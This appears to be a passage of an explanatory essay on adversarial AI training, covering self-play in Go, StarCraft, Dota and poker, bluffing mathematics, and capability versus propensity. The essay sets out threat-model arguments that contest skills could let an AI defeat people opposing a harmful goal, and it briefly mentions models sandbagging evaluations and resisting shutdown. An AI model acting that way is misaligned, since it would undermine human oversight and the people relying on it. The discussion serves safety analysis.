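# What AI systems gain from being trained to beat people at games, security testing, negotiation and litigation

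## What does training an AI to beat people involve, and why might it matter?

An AI system trying to prove a theorem has no opponent. The theorem may be very hard, but it stays equally hard however many times the system tries. But when an AI system bargains over the price of a house for a buyer, the seller keeps their lowest acceptable price secret, watches how quickly the buyer's offers rise, and changes strategy after noticing that the buyer is in a hurry.

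Developers may well train the same system both on tasks with an opponent and on tasks without one. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, sketched how a company might build a very capable general system by training it on a huge variety of tasks, such as "winning games or proving theorems". The difference between these two tasks matters for safety because only games give a system practice at overcoming someone who wants it to fail.

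An *approved adversarial task* is one that the people who commission it regard as legitimate and that succeeds only if other people who are trying to prevent it fail. *Adversarial skill* is the ability to reach a goal while an intelligent opponent works against it. Approved adversarial tasks range from board games to lawsuits. They include negotiating a price, because a seller who is willing to sell still resists the buyer's price. Other examples are StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time; Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances by talking; and penetration testing, which is breaking into a client's computer network with the client's permission to find its weak points.

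| Contest | What is hidden | Who the opponent is | Is language used? | Do the actions touch the real world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Nothing | One player | No | No |
| StarCraft | Whatever lies outside the sight of a player's own units | Usually one player | No | No |
| Poker | The other players' cards | One or more players | Not needed; the bets carry the signals | Only through the money at stake |
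| Diplomacy | Other players' private talks, and everyone's orders until all reveal them | Six players, any of whom may be an ally for a while | Yes | No |
| Penetration testing | The layout of the network, its flaws, what the defenders are watching | The people who built and guard the network | Sometimes, as in a fake email to an employee | Yes, unless the network is a practice copy |
| Negotiation | The other side's limits, alternatives and deadlines | A party who usually wants a deal too | Yes | Yes |
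| Litigation | The other side's strategy, its price for settling, and some of its evidence at first | The opposing party and its lawyers, before a judge or jury | Yes | Yes |

The rows near the bottom most resemble the situations that worry people, but the training methods with the strongest theoretical support are those for the top row.

### How the training works

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and from time to time it gets a number, called the reward. Training then makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim as maximising the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor between 0 and 1. In a contest, the reward can be simply 1 for a win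 and −1 for a loss. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to explain to the system how to win. But a reward that depends only on the result is the same whether the system wins by foresight or by trickery.

Designers can build a distinction between honest play and cheating into the rewards. Cotra imagined training a system on chess, StarCraft, Go and poker, sometimes giving it a chance to cheat unnoticed, and rewarding a win by cheating much less than an honest loss.

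A *zero-sum game* is a contest in which one side's gain is the other side's loss, so the payoffs always add up to zero. Go is zero-sum, and so is poker if no casino takes a cut. The house sale isn't, because buyer and seller can both end up better off than with no deal, even while they haggle over the price.

*Self-play* is training in which a system's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. A system learns little from opponents that are much stronger or weaker than it is, and a copy is always about the right strength. A copy can also play millions of games, which no human opponent could do.

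Whether self-play produces a good strategy depends on the game. The natural target is an *equilibrium strategy*, which belongs to a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably reaches an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as Go, where players take turns and everyone can see the whole position and its history. Poker does not have perfect information because some cards are hidden, and self-play can cycle through strategies without settling on an equilibrium.

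Rock-paper-scissors shows the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose a program always trains against its latest version. If that version plays rock, the program learns paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but none is better than the first. This lack of progress shows up in the program's *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent would gain against its strategy, compared with the value of the game. If a win counts as 1, "always rock" has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent who plays paper wins every round. Choosing among the three at random has an exploitability of 0. A common fix, which Zhang and colleagues include in their general description of the field, is to keep a population of past versions, train each new version against opponents drawn from it, and then add the new version to the population.

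All of this can happen without a human taking part. A program that learns by self-play and goes on to beat people may never have played against a person during training.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system's *capacity* is what it could do if it tried, and its *disposition* is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Researchers usually call these "capability" and "propensity". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as something the system would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. Their example is a model that could instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits the "if it tried" definition to philosophical work by Harding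 and Sharadin from 2024.

A model's capacity is hard to measure because a model that declines to play, or plays badly on purpose, looks weaker than it is. The European Union's code of practice for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, reproduced on the site *AI Act Documents*, therefore calls for "elicitation". This means adjusting a model's prompts, tools and training until tests bring out the full range of what it can do, and guarding against models that underperform when they detect a test. The code lists capabilities separately from propensities. The capabilities include offensive hacking, long-range strategising, and the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The propensities include the tendency to use such abilities harmfully. Deceit is on both lists, which seems right because being able to deceive well is different from doing it habitually.

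A contest result mixes the two. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the case of a system with excellent communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which will do worse at persuasion tasks than its skills would suggest. They also offer some mathematics for pulling the two apart. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task is

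σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the chance rises. More ability never hurts. Tendencies don't work like that, as any poker player knows: the player who never gambles and the player who always gambles both lose money. So they multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

and rescale the product so that its peak is 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while it lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They tried this on six families of language models and four tendencies, such as risk aversion and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, and predicted the models' performance better from abilities and tendencies together than from either alone. None of the four tendencies was deceit, so the finding supports the method more than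 it tells anyone about dangerous behaviour.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, and it found that general capability was "largely decoupled" from safety under pressure. If that holds up, what a system can do doesn't show what it is inclined to do, or the reverse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that tests of dangerous capabilities don't establish how likely harm is, and that judging this requires assessing the system's propensity to use those capabilities.

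### The argument for worrying

The case that training on legitimate contests matters for safety goes like this:

1. People want some tasks done against opposition, and will train AI systems to do them.
2. Success at those tasks needs skills such as predicting, outplanning and misleading opponents.
3. Those skills do not depend on whether anybody approves of the goal.
4. So a system that wins approved contests has some capacity to defeat people who oppose a harmful goal.

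The conclusion is only about capacity. A system could have every skill in premise 2 and no inclination to use them against anyone. The conclusion is also limited to "some" because the argument provides no basis for estimating how much.

Premise 1 is hardly in doubt. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) already cited human-level play at StarCraft 2, from 2019, and at Diplomacy. Premise 2 is truer of some contests than others. Go rewards planning and prediction, but both players see the whole board, so they have no hidden information to lie about. The argument depends mostly on premise 3.

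The best-known statement of the idea behind premise 3 comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. His 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" lists reasons to expect that AI far smarter than people would kill everyone. Point 8 is that the methods that best solve the problems people want solved will also readily solve problems people would rather leave unsolved. For example, a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the same skill works for both. It follows, in point 9, that the builders of a safe and powerful system would be running something that could kill everybody, and would depend on having designed it not to. In the terms used above, Yudkowsky expects safety to depend entirely on disposition, because he expects none from gaps in capacity.

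Point 8 is a sentence and an analogy, with no experiment behind it. The analogy works well where approval, like paint, makes no difference to how the task is done. In Diplomacy, for example, a lie that fools a rival has the same structure whether or not the players have agreed to a game that allows lying. It is harder to say how far the analogy applies to the other contests.

Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, supply a mechanism that the car analogy lacks. They consider AI that could do scientific research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and point out that such research repeatedly runs into unforeseen obstacles. Storing an answer to every obstacle in advance takes an enormous amount of computation and fails when a new class of obstacle appears. The alternative is a system that keeps pursuing a goal and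 works out a way around each obstacle as it arises. They argue that such a system can probably get past obstacles its makers never meant it to get past.

They mention opponents only in passing, writing that in adversarial settings, other agents facing a system "seek out and play strategies that it has the least experience with". Human opponents look for weaknesses in this way, so a system that keeps beating good ones would seem to need flexible rather than stored competence. If so, contests are unusually good training for the ability that premise 3 is about.

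Gillen and Barnett limit their inference to similar obstacles, though. A system that has overcome a hundred obstacles can likely overcome another "in roughly the same reference class", but a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke may still be helpless once someone knocks it to the ground.

### Where the argument could fail

The skill may be tied to one game. Cotra, who is not an optimist about AI risk, observed that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, arguably memorised a great many specific sequences of moves, having played far more games than any human could. She thought language models, by contrast, have to predict too many kinds of text too accurately to rely on memorising, which pushes them to learn general principles such as how cause and effect work. If she is right, a system trained on a single game learns little that it can use elsewhere, and the concern is mainly about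 general models that also train on contests. Researchers can measure how much those models apply what they learn from contests to other tasks.

The skill may also fail against unfamiliar opposition, even in the contest where the system learned it. Ngo and colleagues call this capability misgeneralisation, in which the system becomes incompetent outside its training conditions. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system stays competent but pursues the wrong thing. They illustrate the second with an experiment by Langosco and others in a toy world where an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each. During training, boxes outnumbered keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent kept efficiently collecting keys it had no use for. Of the two failures, only capability misgeneralisation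 blocks the argument, because the danger at issue is a system that keeps its skill in new circumstances but pursues the wrong aim.

Finally, the skill may be general and robust but still not enough to overcome people who oppose a harmful goal. Unlike a Go player, they can unplug the computer, change the rules halfway through, call the police and bring in others, including people with their own AI systems. Besides capabilities and propensities, the EU's code counts a model's access to tools, the level of human oversight and the balance between attack and defence among the sources of risk. Beating one opponent at a time, under rules that both sides follow, doesn't measure those last three factors.

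## What do Go and StarCraft programs learn by playing against themselves?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned to imitate human experts before it improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started from random moves instead of imitating experts. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind then generalised the method into AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

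Self-play can produce superhuman play at board games. What the programs learn matters more for the argument about safety, because it determines whether anyone could use their skill outside the game.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, indicating which moves are probably worth considering. It also outputs a number v between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The network computes both outputs in one pass, without looking ahead.

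The search looks ahead from the current position by following one move, then a reply, then a reply to that, until it reaches a position the network hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update a running average for every move on the path. The search then starts again from the current position. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero did this 800 times for each move of its training games.

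At each position along the way, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N/(1 + n).

Q is the move's running average, from the point of view of the player choosing. P is the probability the network gave the move. N counts how often the search has tried any move from this position, and n counts how often it has tried this one. The constant c sets how much the search explores. So Q favours moves that have worked out well, while the rest of the formula favours moves with a high P that the search has barely tried.

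Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries from some position. It has tried move A 60 times, and A has a P of 0.5 and a Q of 0.10, so A scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.18. It has tried move B only 4 times, and B has a P of 0.1 and a Q of 0.05, so B scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25. The search tries B next, even though A has the higher Q. Each try of B raises its n and shrinks its bonus, so if B keeps turning out worse, the search goes back to A.

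The same rule picks the opponent's moves inside the tree, so AlphaZero plans against an imaginary opponent that is as good as itself and tries just as hard to win. This is planning under opposition without opponent modelling. The network's input is the board, the last few positions and some facts about the state of the game, such as who may still castle. Nothing in it describes the other player, so AlphaZero would plan the same way against a champion and a beginner.

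The training loop then goes like this:

1. The program plays a game against itself, running a search before every move and favouring the moves that the search tried most often.
2. For each position, it stores the share of tries that went to each move, π, and the final result of the game, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. It adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p + λ‖θ‖², where p is the network's list of move probabilities.
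4. It plays the next games with the adjusted network.

The first term in step 3 measures the error in the predicted result. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's, and the last term discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training on those moves improves the guess, and a better guess makes the next search stronger.

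Much of AlphaGo Zero's apparent knowledge of Go is calculation about the current position. Silver and colleagues tested a larger version of the program, trained for 40 days, with and without search. Its network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the network with search had a rating of 5,185. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger side should win about 75% of the time. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol rated 3,739, so AlphaGo Zero without search would have been a good deal weaker than that version.

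### What the board-game programs learned

AlphaGo Zero's style changed in recognisable stages. After three hours of training, it captured as many stones as it could, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it showed some understanding of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. It was late to understand ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although people learn them in their first lessons. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate strong human players. That network predicted human moves more accurately but lost to the self-taught one, so AlphaGo Zero's strength can't have come from playing more like a person.

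AlphaZero learned to sacrifice chess pieces for a long-term advantage. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It made such sacrifices in several games because its training rewarded it only at the end of a game, so a piece was worth keeping only as far as it helped to win.

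AlphaZero gives up a valuable chess piece for an advantage much later in the game when it predicts that the resulting position will lead to a better result. A person who makes a similar sacrifice in a fight is showing patience and foresight, which are useful against all sorts of opponents, but AlphaZero's predictions are tied to arrangements of chess pieces.

### AlphaStar and its league

This method can't handle the added difficulties of StarCraft, where players act in real time, can't see most of the enemy's army, and choose at each step among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain why random exploration fails in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units might do better with aircraft, but using them well takes a long sequence of correct actions. Clumsy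 attempts do worse than sticking with ground units, so the program never discovers what aircraft can do.

DeepMind's solution was to first train AlphaStar to predict players' actions, using 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for winning and penalized it when its choices drifted too far from those of the imitation stage, so that it kept trying the variety of strategies humans use.

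Imitation doesn't remove the rock-paper-scissors problem, though, and StarCraft has many strategies that beat one another in circles. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a *league*, a population of current and past versions that grew to almost 900 players. The main agents, one for each of the game's three playable races, were meant to become good all round. Other agents, called "exploiters", trained alongside them. Some looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and others for weaknesses that the whole league shared. An exploiter could succeed with a single trick that a decent player would see through, as long as its targets didn't. The main agents then met that trick in training and had to learn to counter it.

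Matchmaking pushed in the same direction. When the league drew an opponent from its past players, it gave each one a weight of

(1 − x)^p,

where x is the share of games that the main agent wins against that opponent, and p sets how strongly the draw favours difficult ones. Take p = 2 and two possible opponents, one that the agent beats 90% of the time and one that it beats 50% of the time. Their weights are 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.5² = 0.25, so the agent meets the harder opponent in 0.25/0.26 of its games, or about 96%. An opponent that it always beats gets a weight of zero. The rule also stops a good average from hiding one terrible match-up, because the league keeps sending the agent back to whoever beats it.

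After 44 days of this training, DeepMind entered AlphaStar under anonymous accounts on the game's public matchmaking system. To keep the contest about strategy, AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map as people do and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In a side experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that allowing faster play made AlphaStar worse. They suspect that it spent its training refining quick manoeuvres instead of learning more strategies.

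AlphaStar played anonymously, so its rating measures how it performed against people who had no chance to study it. DeepMind didn't test how it would perform against someone who played it repeatedly. Other researchers later found ways to beat even superhuman Go programs.

OpenAI Five, from the same year, gives some idea of what happens when many people try to beat such a program. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes attack each other's bases, and it learned by playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Berner, Brockman and colleagues then opened it to the public for four days to see whether creative play could exploit it, as they report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That rate is slightly inflated because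 the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned counted as wins, but only 29 of the 3,193 teams ever beat it. The game was also simplified, with 17 of the usual 117 heroes and hand-written scripts for tasks such as choosing the order in which heroes bought their equipment.

### Why the skill stays inside the game

AlphaZero's Go network takes in 17 grids of 19 × 19 points and outputs 362 numbers, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Its chess network takes in 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares and outputs 4,672 numbers. The Go network can't take a chess position or a contract as input, and its outputs can only represent Go moves. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights each time.

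Even small changes within one game cause trouble. When StarCraft's publisher changed the set of official maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's test, DeepMind played only on the four familiar maps that remained, to avoid retraining AlphaStar. OpenAI had a similar problem with Dota 2, whose makers kept updating it. Berner and colleagues developed techniques, which they called "surgery", for modifying a trained network to fit a changed game while preserving its level of play, so that training could continue. They did this more than twenty times in ten months, and they moved to one new version of the game eight days before the match against OG. Much of the skill carried over from one version of Dota 2 to the next, but engineers had to adapt the network.

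The training method transfers much better to other tasks. AlphaZero used one network architecture and nearly identical settings for all three board games, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls surprising, given how different the games are. OpenAI used the same training platform, Rapid, for its Dota 2 program and its work on robotic manipulation.

But self-play requires software that can simulate the contest. AlphaZero's search needs a perfect simulator of the rules to work out what position follows from each move. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five didn't use that kind of search, but they still needed software that could run the contest an enormous number of times and determine who won. DeepMind ran 16,000 StarCraft matches at once for each agent in training. A house sale or a lawsuit doesn't come with such software, and a program trained on a poor simulation would learn to exploit the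 simulation's inaccuracies.

So the general argument for worrying about approved contests fails for these programs. AlphaZero couldn't resist being switched off, because its network has no input that could represent the switch. The argument has to rest on someone using the same methods to train a new program for a more dangerous contest, or on systems that can take in more than a board.

### Language models at the same games

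General language models take in chess positions, emails and court filings alike as text, so the input format no longer confines a skill to one game. Until recently, though, these models had little skill at these games to transfer.

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where general-purpose models play each other in public. The chess news site Chessdom reported that OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition, in which the models played by text alone, without tools or any check on whether their moves were legal. By February 2026, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in both chess and Werewolf, a party game in which some players must lie about who they are.

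Topping a ranking of language models shows only that a model beats other language models. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested models against a chess engine with known ratings and put o3, on its low reasoning setting, at about 758 Elo, a little above average and far below master level. A smaller model trained specifically on chess can do much better, as in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), where a version of Meta's Llama reached an estimated 2,630.

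By October 2026 general models had improved a lot, but specialized ones were still ahead. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) introduces QUEEN, a language model that learned from the results of chess search over seven rounds, much as AlphaZero's network does. Its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697. That was more than 600 points above a general model listed as SOL and more than 450 above one listed as GEMINI, putting those two near 2,100 and 2,250. These papers use different rating scales, so the ratings can't be compared precisely with o3's 758. Still, models without QUEEN's training now seem to play chess better than most people who play it regularly.

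Language models have further to go in StarCraft. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) trained a small language model that won 73% of its games against level 7 of the game's built-in computer opponents. That level, which *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists as "Élite", is the highest that doesn't cheat. AlphaStar beat the Elite opponent in 96% of games in one match-up after training by imitation alone, before any league games. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) still tested its language model agents on levels 5 and 6.

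Language models can also rank differently when they play against one another. *Orak* (2025) tested them on twelve video games, including the fighting game *Street Fighter III*. When eight models fought one another, the small model Minitron-8B did best, though results from the ordinary version of the test had not suggested it would. Tests without a live opponent may therefore be a poor measure of adversarial skill.

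A language model's skill at a game may not become general just because the model can talk about the game. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a version of LoGos, a language model built to recommend and explain Go moves, by making small changes to the board and checking whether the model's use of Go terms changed to match. It often didn't, and earlier work had found sensible moves alongside wrong explanations. If a model can pick a good move but can't describe the position correctly, at least some of its skill is probably stored as patterns of stones, much as in AlphaZero, and would be of little use in an argument with a person.

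## What does poker teach a program about bluffing?

Go players can both see the whole board, but poker players hide their cards, and a bet can reveal a lot about what they hold. Suppose a player bets only with good cards. Opponents who notice will fold whenever that player bets, so the good cards win very little. The player can fix this by bluffing, which means betting with some bad cards too. But if the player bluffs with every bad hand, opponents can call. The value of a bluff therefore depends on how often the player bluffs, as Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out, and good play has to be partly random.

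Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, then both at Carnegie Mellon University, built the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus. They measure a strategy by its exploitability, which is how much more it loses to the best possible reply than an optimal strategy would. Even a partly random strategy can have an exploitability well above zero. Suppose a player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent can't predict any single throw but can still exploit the lean towards rock by always playing paper, which wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. If each game is worth one point, the player loses an average of 0.25 points a game. No other reply does better against this player, and an optimal player would break even, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25.

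### Bluffing with three cards

In 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn worked out how often to bluff in a tiny version of poker. People commonly thought at the time that bluffing was a matter of psychology that mathematics couldn't explain. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* describes a game with two players and three cards, now usually a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a card. The first player then bets one more chip or checks (declines to bet). After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can fold and lose one chip, or call and compare cards, with two chips at stake for each player.

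Some decisions are easy. Nobody should fold the king or call with the jack. The first player shouldn't bet with the queen, because an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call. So a first player who bets has a king or a jack.

The hard decision belongs to a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 if the bet is a bluff and loses 2 if it isn't. If q is the chance of a bluff, calling and folding are equally good when

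2q − 2(1 − q) = −1, which gives q = 1/4.

Loriente and Diez (2023) find the same threshold in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Kuhn Poker*. If fewer than a quarter of the first player's bets are bluffs, an opponent holding the queen should always fold, so the first player would do better to bluff more. If more than a quarter are bluffs, the opponent should always call, so the first player would do better to bluff less. An opponent with the queen is equally likely to be facing the jack or the king, so to keep bluffs at a quarter of bets, the first player has to bet the king three times as often as the jack. Kuhn found that the first player can bet the king as often as they like, provided they keep to this ratio.

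The second player needs to be unpredictable too. A first player who checks with the jack loses 1. Bluffing loses 2 against the king, while against the queen it wins 1 or loses 2, depending on whether the queen folds or calls. If the queen calls with probability c, bluffing and checking come out equal when

½(−2) + ½(1 − 3c) = −1, which gives c = 1/3.

In the simplest equilibrium to calculate, the first player always checks. The second player then bets every king and a third of jacks, and the first player calls a bet with every king and a third of queens. The six possible deals are equally likely.

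| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

These results add up to −1/3, and dividing by the six deals gives −1/18. This is the value of the game to the first player, who loses between five and six chips per hundred hands even with perfect play. Kuhn suggests that the disadvantage comes from acting first. Equilibrium play guarantees a player at least the value of the game, so two perfect players who alternate seats will break even.

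The right amount of bluffing also depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn showed that if the bet is at least twice the ante, the chip each player puts in at the start, neither player should bluff at all. With a bet that large, bluffs against a king lose at least as much as successful bluffs gain. Working this out requires no knowledge of the other player's character.

### How a program learns to bluff

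Texas hold'em is too big to solve by hand. The two-player version with no betting limit, which Libratus played, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Libratus and Pluribus learned their basic strategies by *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a form of self-play that works like this:

1. The program plays a simulated hand against a copy of itself, choosing actions at random to begin with.
2. It goes back over one side's decisions and works out what each alternative would have earned. It can do this because it knows the copy's strategy.
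3. It compares each action's result with the average result of its current strategy, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's regret.
4. The next time it reaches that situation, it chooses actions with higher regret more often. The commonest rule is to choose actions in proportion to their positive regrets.

A program learning to play the jack as first player in Kuhn's game might start by betting half the time. In the first hand, the copy holds the queen and would fold to a bet. Betting would win 1 and checking would lose 1, so the program's strategy averages 0. Betting's regret becomes 1 and checking's becomes −1, and the program now bets every jack. In each of the next two hands, the copy holds the king, so betting loses 2 and checking would have lost only 1. Each hand adds 1 to checking's regret and nothing to betting's, because the program was always betting. Both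 regrets are now 1, so the program goes back to betting half the time.

The current strategy can keep swinging back and forth, but Brown and Sandholm note in *Libratus* that the average strategy over all the hands provably approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The method shrinks each side's average regret towards zero, which means that after enough hands, neither side could have done much better by sticking to any single strategy. Neither can therefore gain much by deviating from the averages, so the averages are close to an equilibrium, and the program learns to bluff without being told to.

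The full game has 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for Libratus to visit even once, so it first solved a simplified game with about 10¹², treating similar hands as identical and a bet of $501 as a bet of $500. During play, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the later rounds of each hand.

Looking ahead is harder in poker than in chess. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first, in secret. If that player searches on the assumption that the opponent will choose evenly among the three moves, every move looks worth 0, and the player may settle on always playing rock. The opponent can then switch to paper. Pluribus guards against this by assuming that each player can choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: Pluribus's basic strategy, and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. Before it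 acts, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't give away its cards.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in two-player poker. It beat all four individually, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is a forced bet that one player makes before the betting starts.) The project used about 25 million core hours of computing (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour), more than half of it for experiments and evaluation.

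That result shows that Libratus could beat four excellent players, but it doesn't measure its exploitability, which is how much it would lose to a perfect opponent. Brown and Sandholm could calculate exploitability exactly only in smaller versions of poker. In those games, Libratus's way of responding to unexpected bet sizes was less than a tenth as exploitable as rounding the bet to a familiar size. There is a stronger result for the simpler two-player game with fixed bet sizes, where Cepheus, a 2015 University of Alberta program, would lose only about a thousandth of a big blind per game to a perfect opponent.

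### Playing the cards or playing the person

An equilibrium strategy can win much less than the best possible strategy against a weak opponent. Suppose the second player in Kuhn's game always folds the queen when facing a bet, but otherwise plays perfectly. A first player in equilibrium gains nothing from this. Their bluffs succeed more often, but their kings win less. Because they bet kings three times as often as they bluff, the two effects cancel exactly, and their average result is still −1/18 a hand.

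A first player who has noticed this timidity can do much better by bluffing with every jack and checking every king. This earns 1/9 a hand from a seat that loses at equilibrium. But it also makes every opening bet a bluff, so if the second player catches on and calls with every queen, the first player loses 7/18 a hand instead of the 1/18 that equilibrium play would have lost.

Brown and Sandholm did not have Libratus target its opponents' mistakes because of this risk. In their 2019 paper on Pluribus, they added that existing methods of exploitation need to observe too many hands to compete with people outside small games. The argument for targeting mistakes is stronger when the opponent is unlikely to adapt. Loriente and Diez found that making one player in Kuhn's game less sophisticated shifts the best strategy towards exploitation.

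Earlier researchers expected programs to need to model their opponents. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes PsOpti, a 2002 program from the University of Alberta that approximated equilibrium play. The professional Gautam Rao beat it by exploiting its inability to model opponents, and its makers concluded that opponent modelling would "almost certainly be necessary" to surpass all human players. A later Alberta program, Polaris, had several strategies and favoured whichever was doing best against the current opponent.

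The later programs suggest that PsOpti's makers were wrong. Nobody can beat an exact equilibrium strategy in the long run just by studying it, so Rao was probably finding holes in PsOpti's approximation, and a better approximation would have smaller ones. Libratus studied its opponents mainly to find and repair holes in its own strategy. Each night it computed better responses to some of the unfamiliar bet sizes the professionals had used most. Brown and Sandholm say that these repairs work against any opponent.

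Equilibrium play can still win comfortably, because people in a complicated game make plenty of mistakes that lose money even against an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them. In Kuhn's game, for example, someone who calls with the jack always loses.

So a program can be superhuman at bluffing without predicting what any particular person believes. Unlike most lies, its bluffs keep working after the opponent learns its habits. In Kuhn's game, a second player who has read the first player's whole strategy still can't tell a king from a jack, or do better than 1/18 a hand. This skill is hiding information, which is different from persuading someone of something false in words, as Diplomacy often requires. The argument for worrying about contests assumes that winning takes skills such as predicting and misleading opponents, but poker programs learned one kind of misleading with very little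 predicting.

### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's mistake can't hurt the other, because whatever one loses the other gains. With three players, a mistake by the second can cost the first money and give it to the third. In a three-player version of Kuhn's game, the second player can even keep the same result while shifting winnings from one rival to the other, with all three still in equilibrium, and the first player can't prevent this by playing perfectly.

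Players may also settle on different equilibria. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of a game in which everyone picks a spot on a ring and tries to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently picks a spot from a different equilibrium, the players probably won't be evenly spaced. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. A three-player game may also lack a single well-defined value, as Nash and Shapley found for some ratios of ante to bet in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*.

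Counterfactual regret minimisation isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in these games. Brown and Sandholm wanted Pluribus to consistently beat excellent players at six-player hold'em, rather than to reach an equilibrium, and they tested it in two ways.

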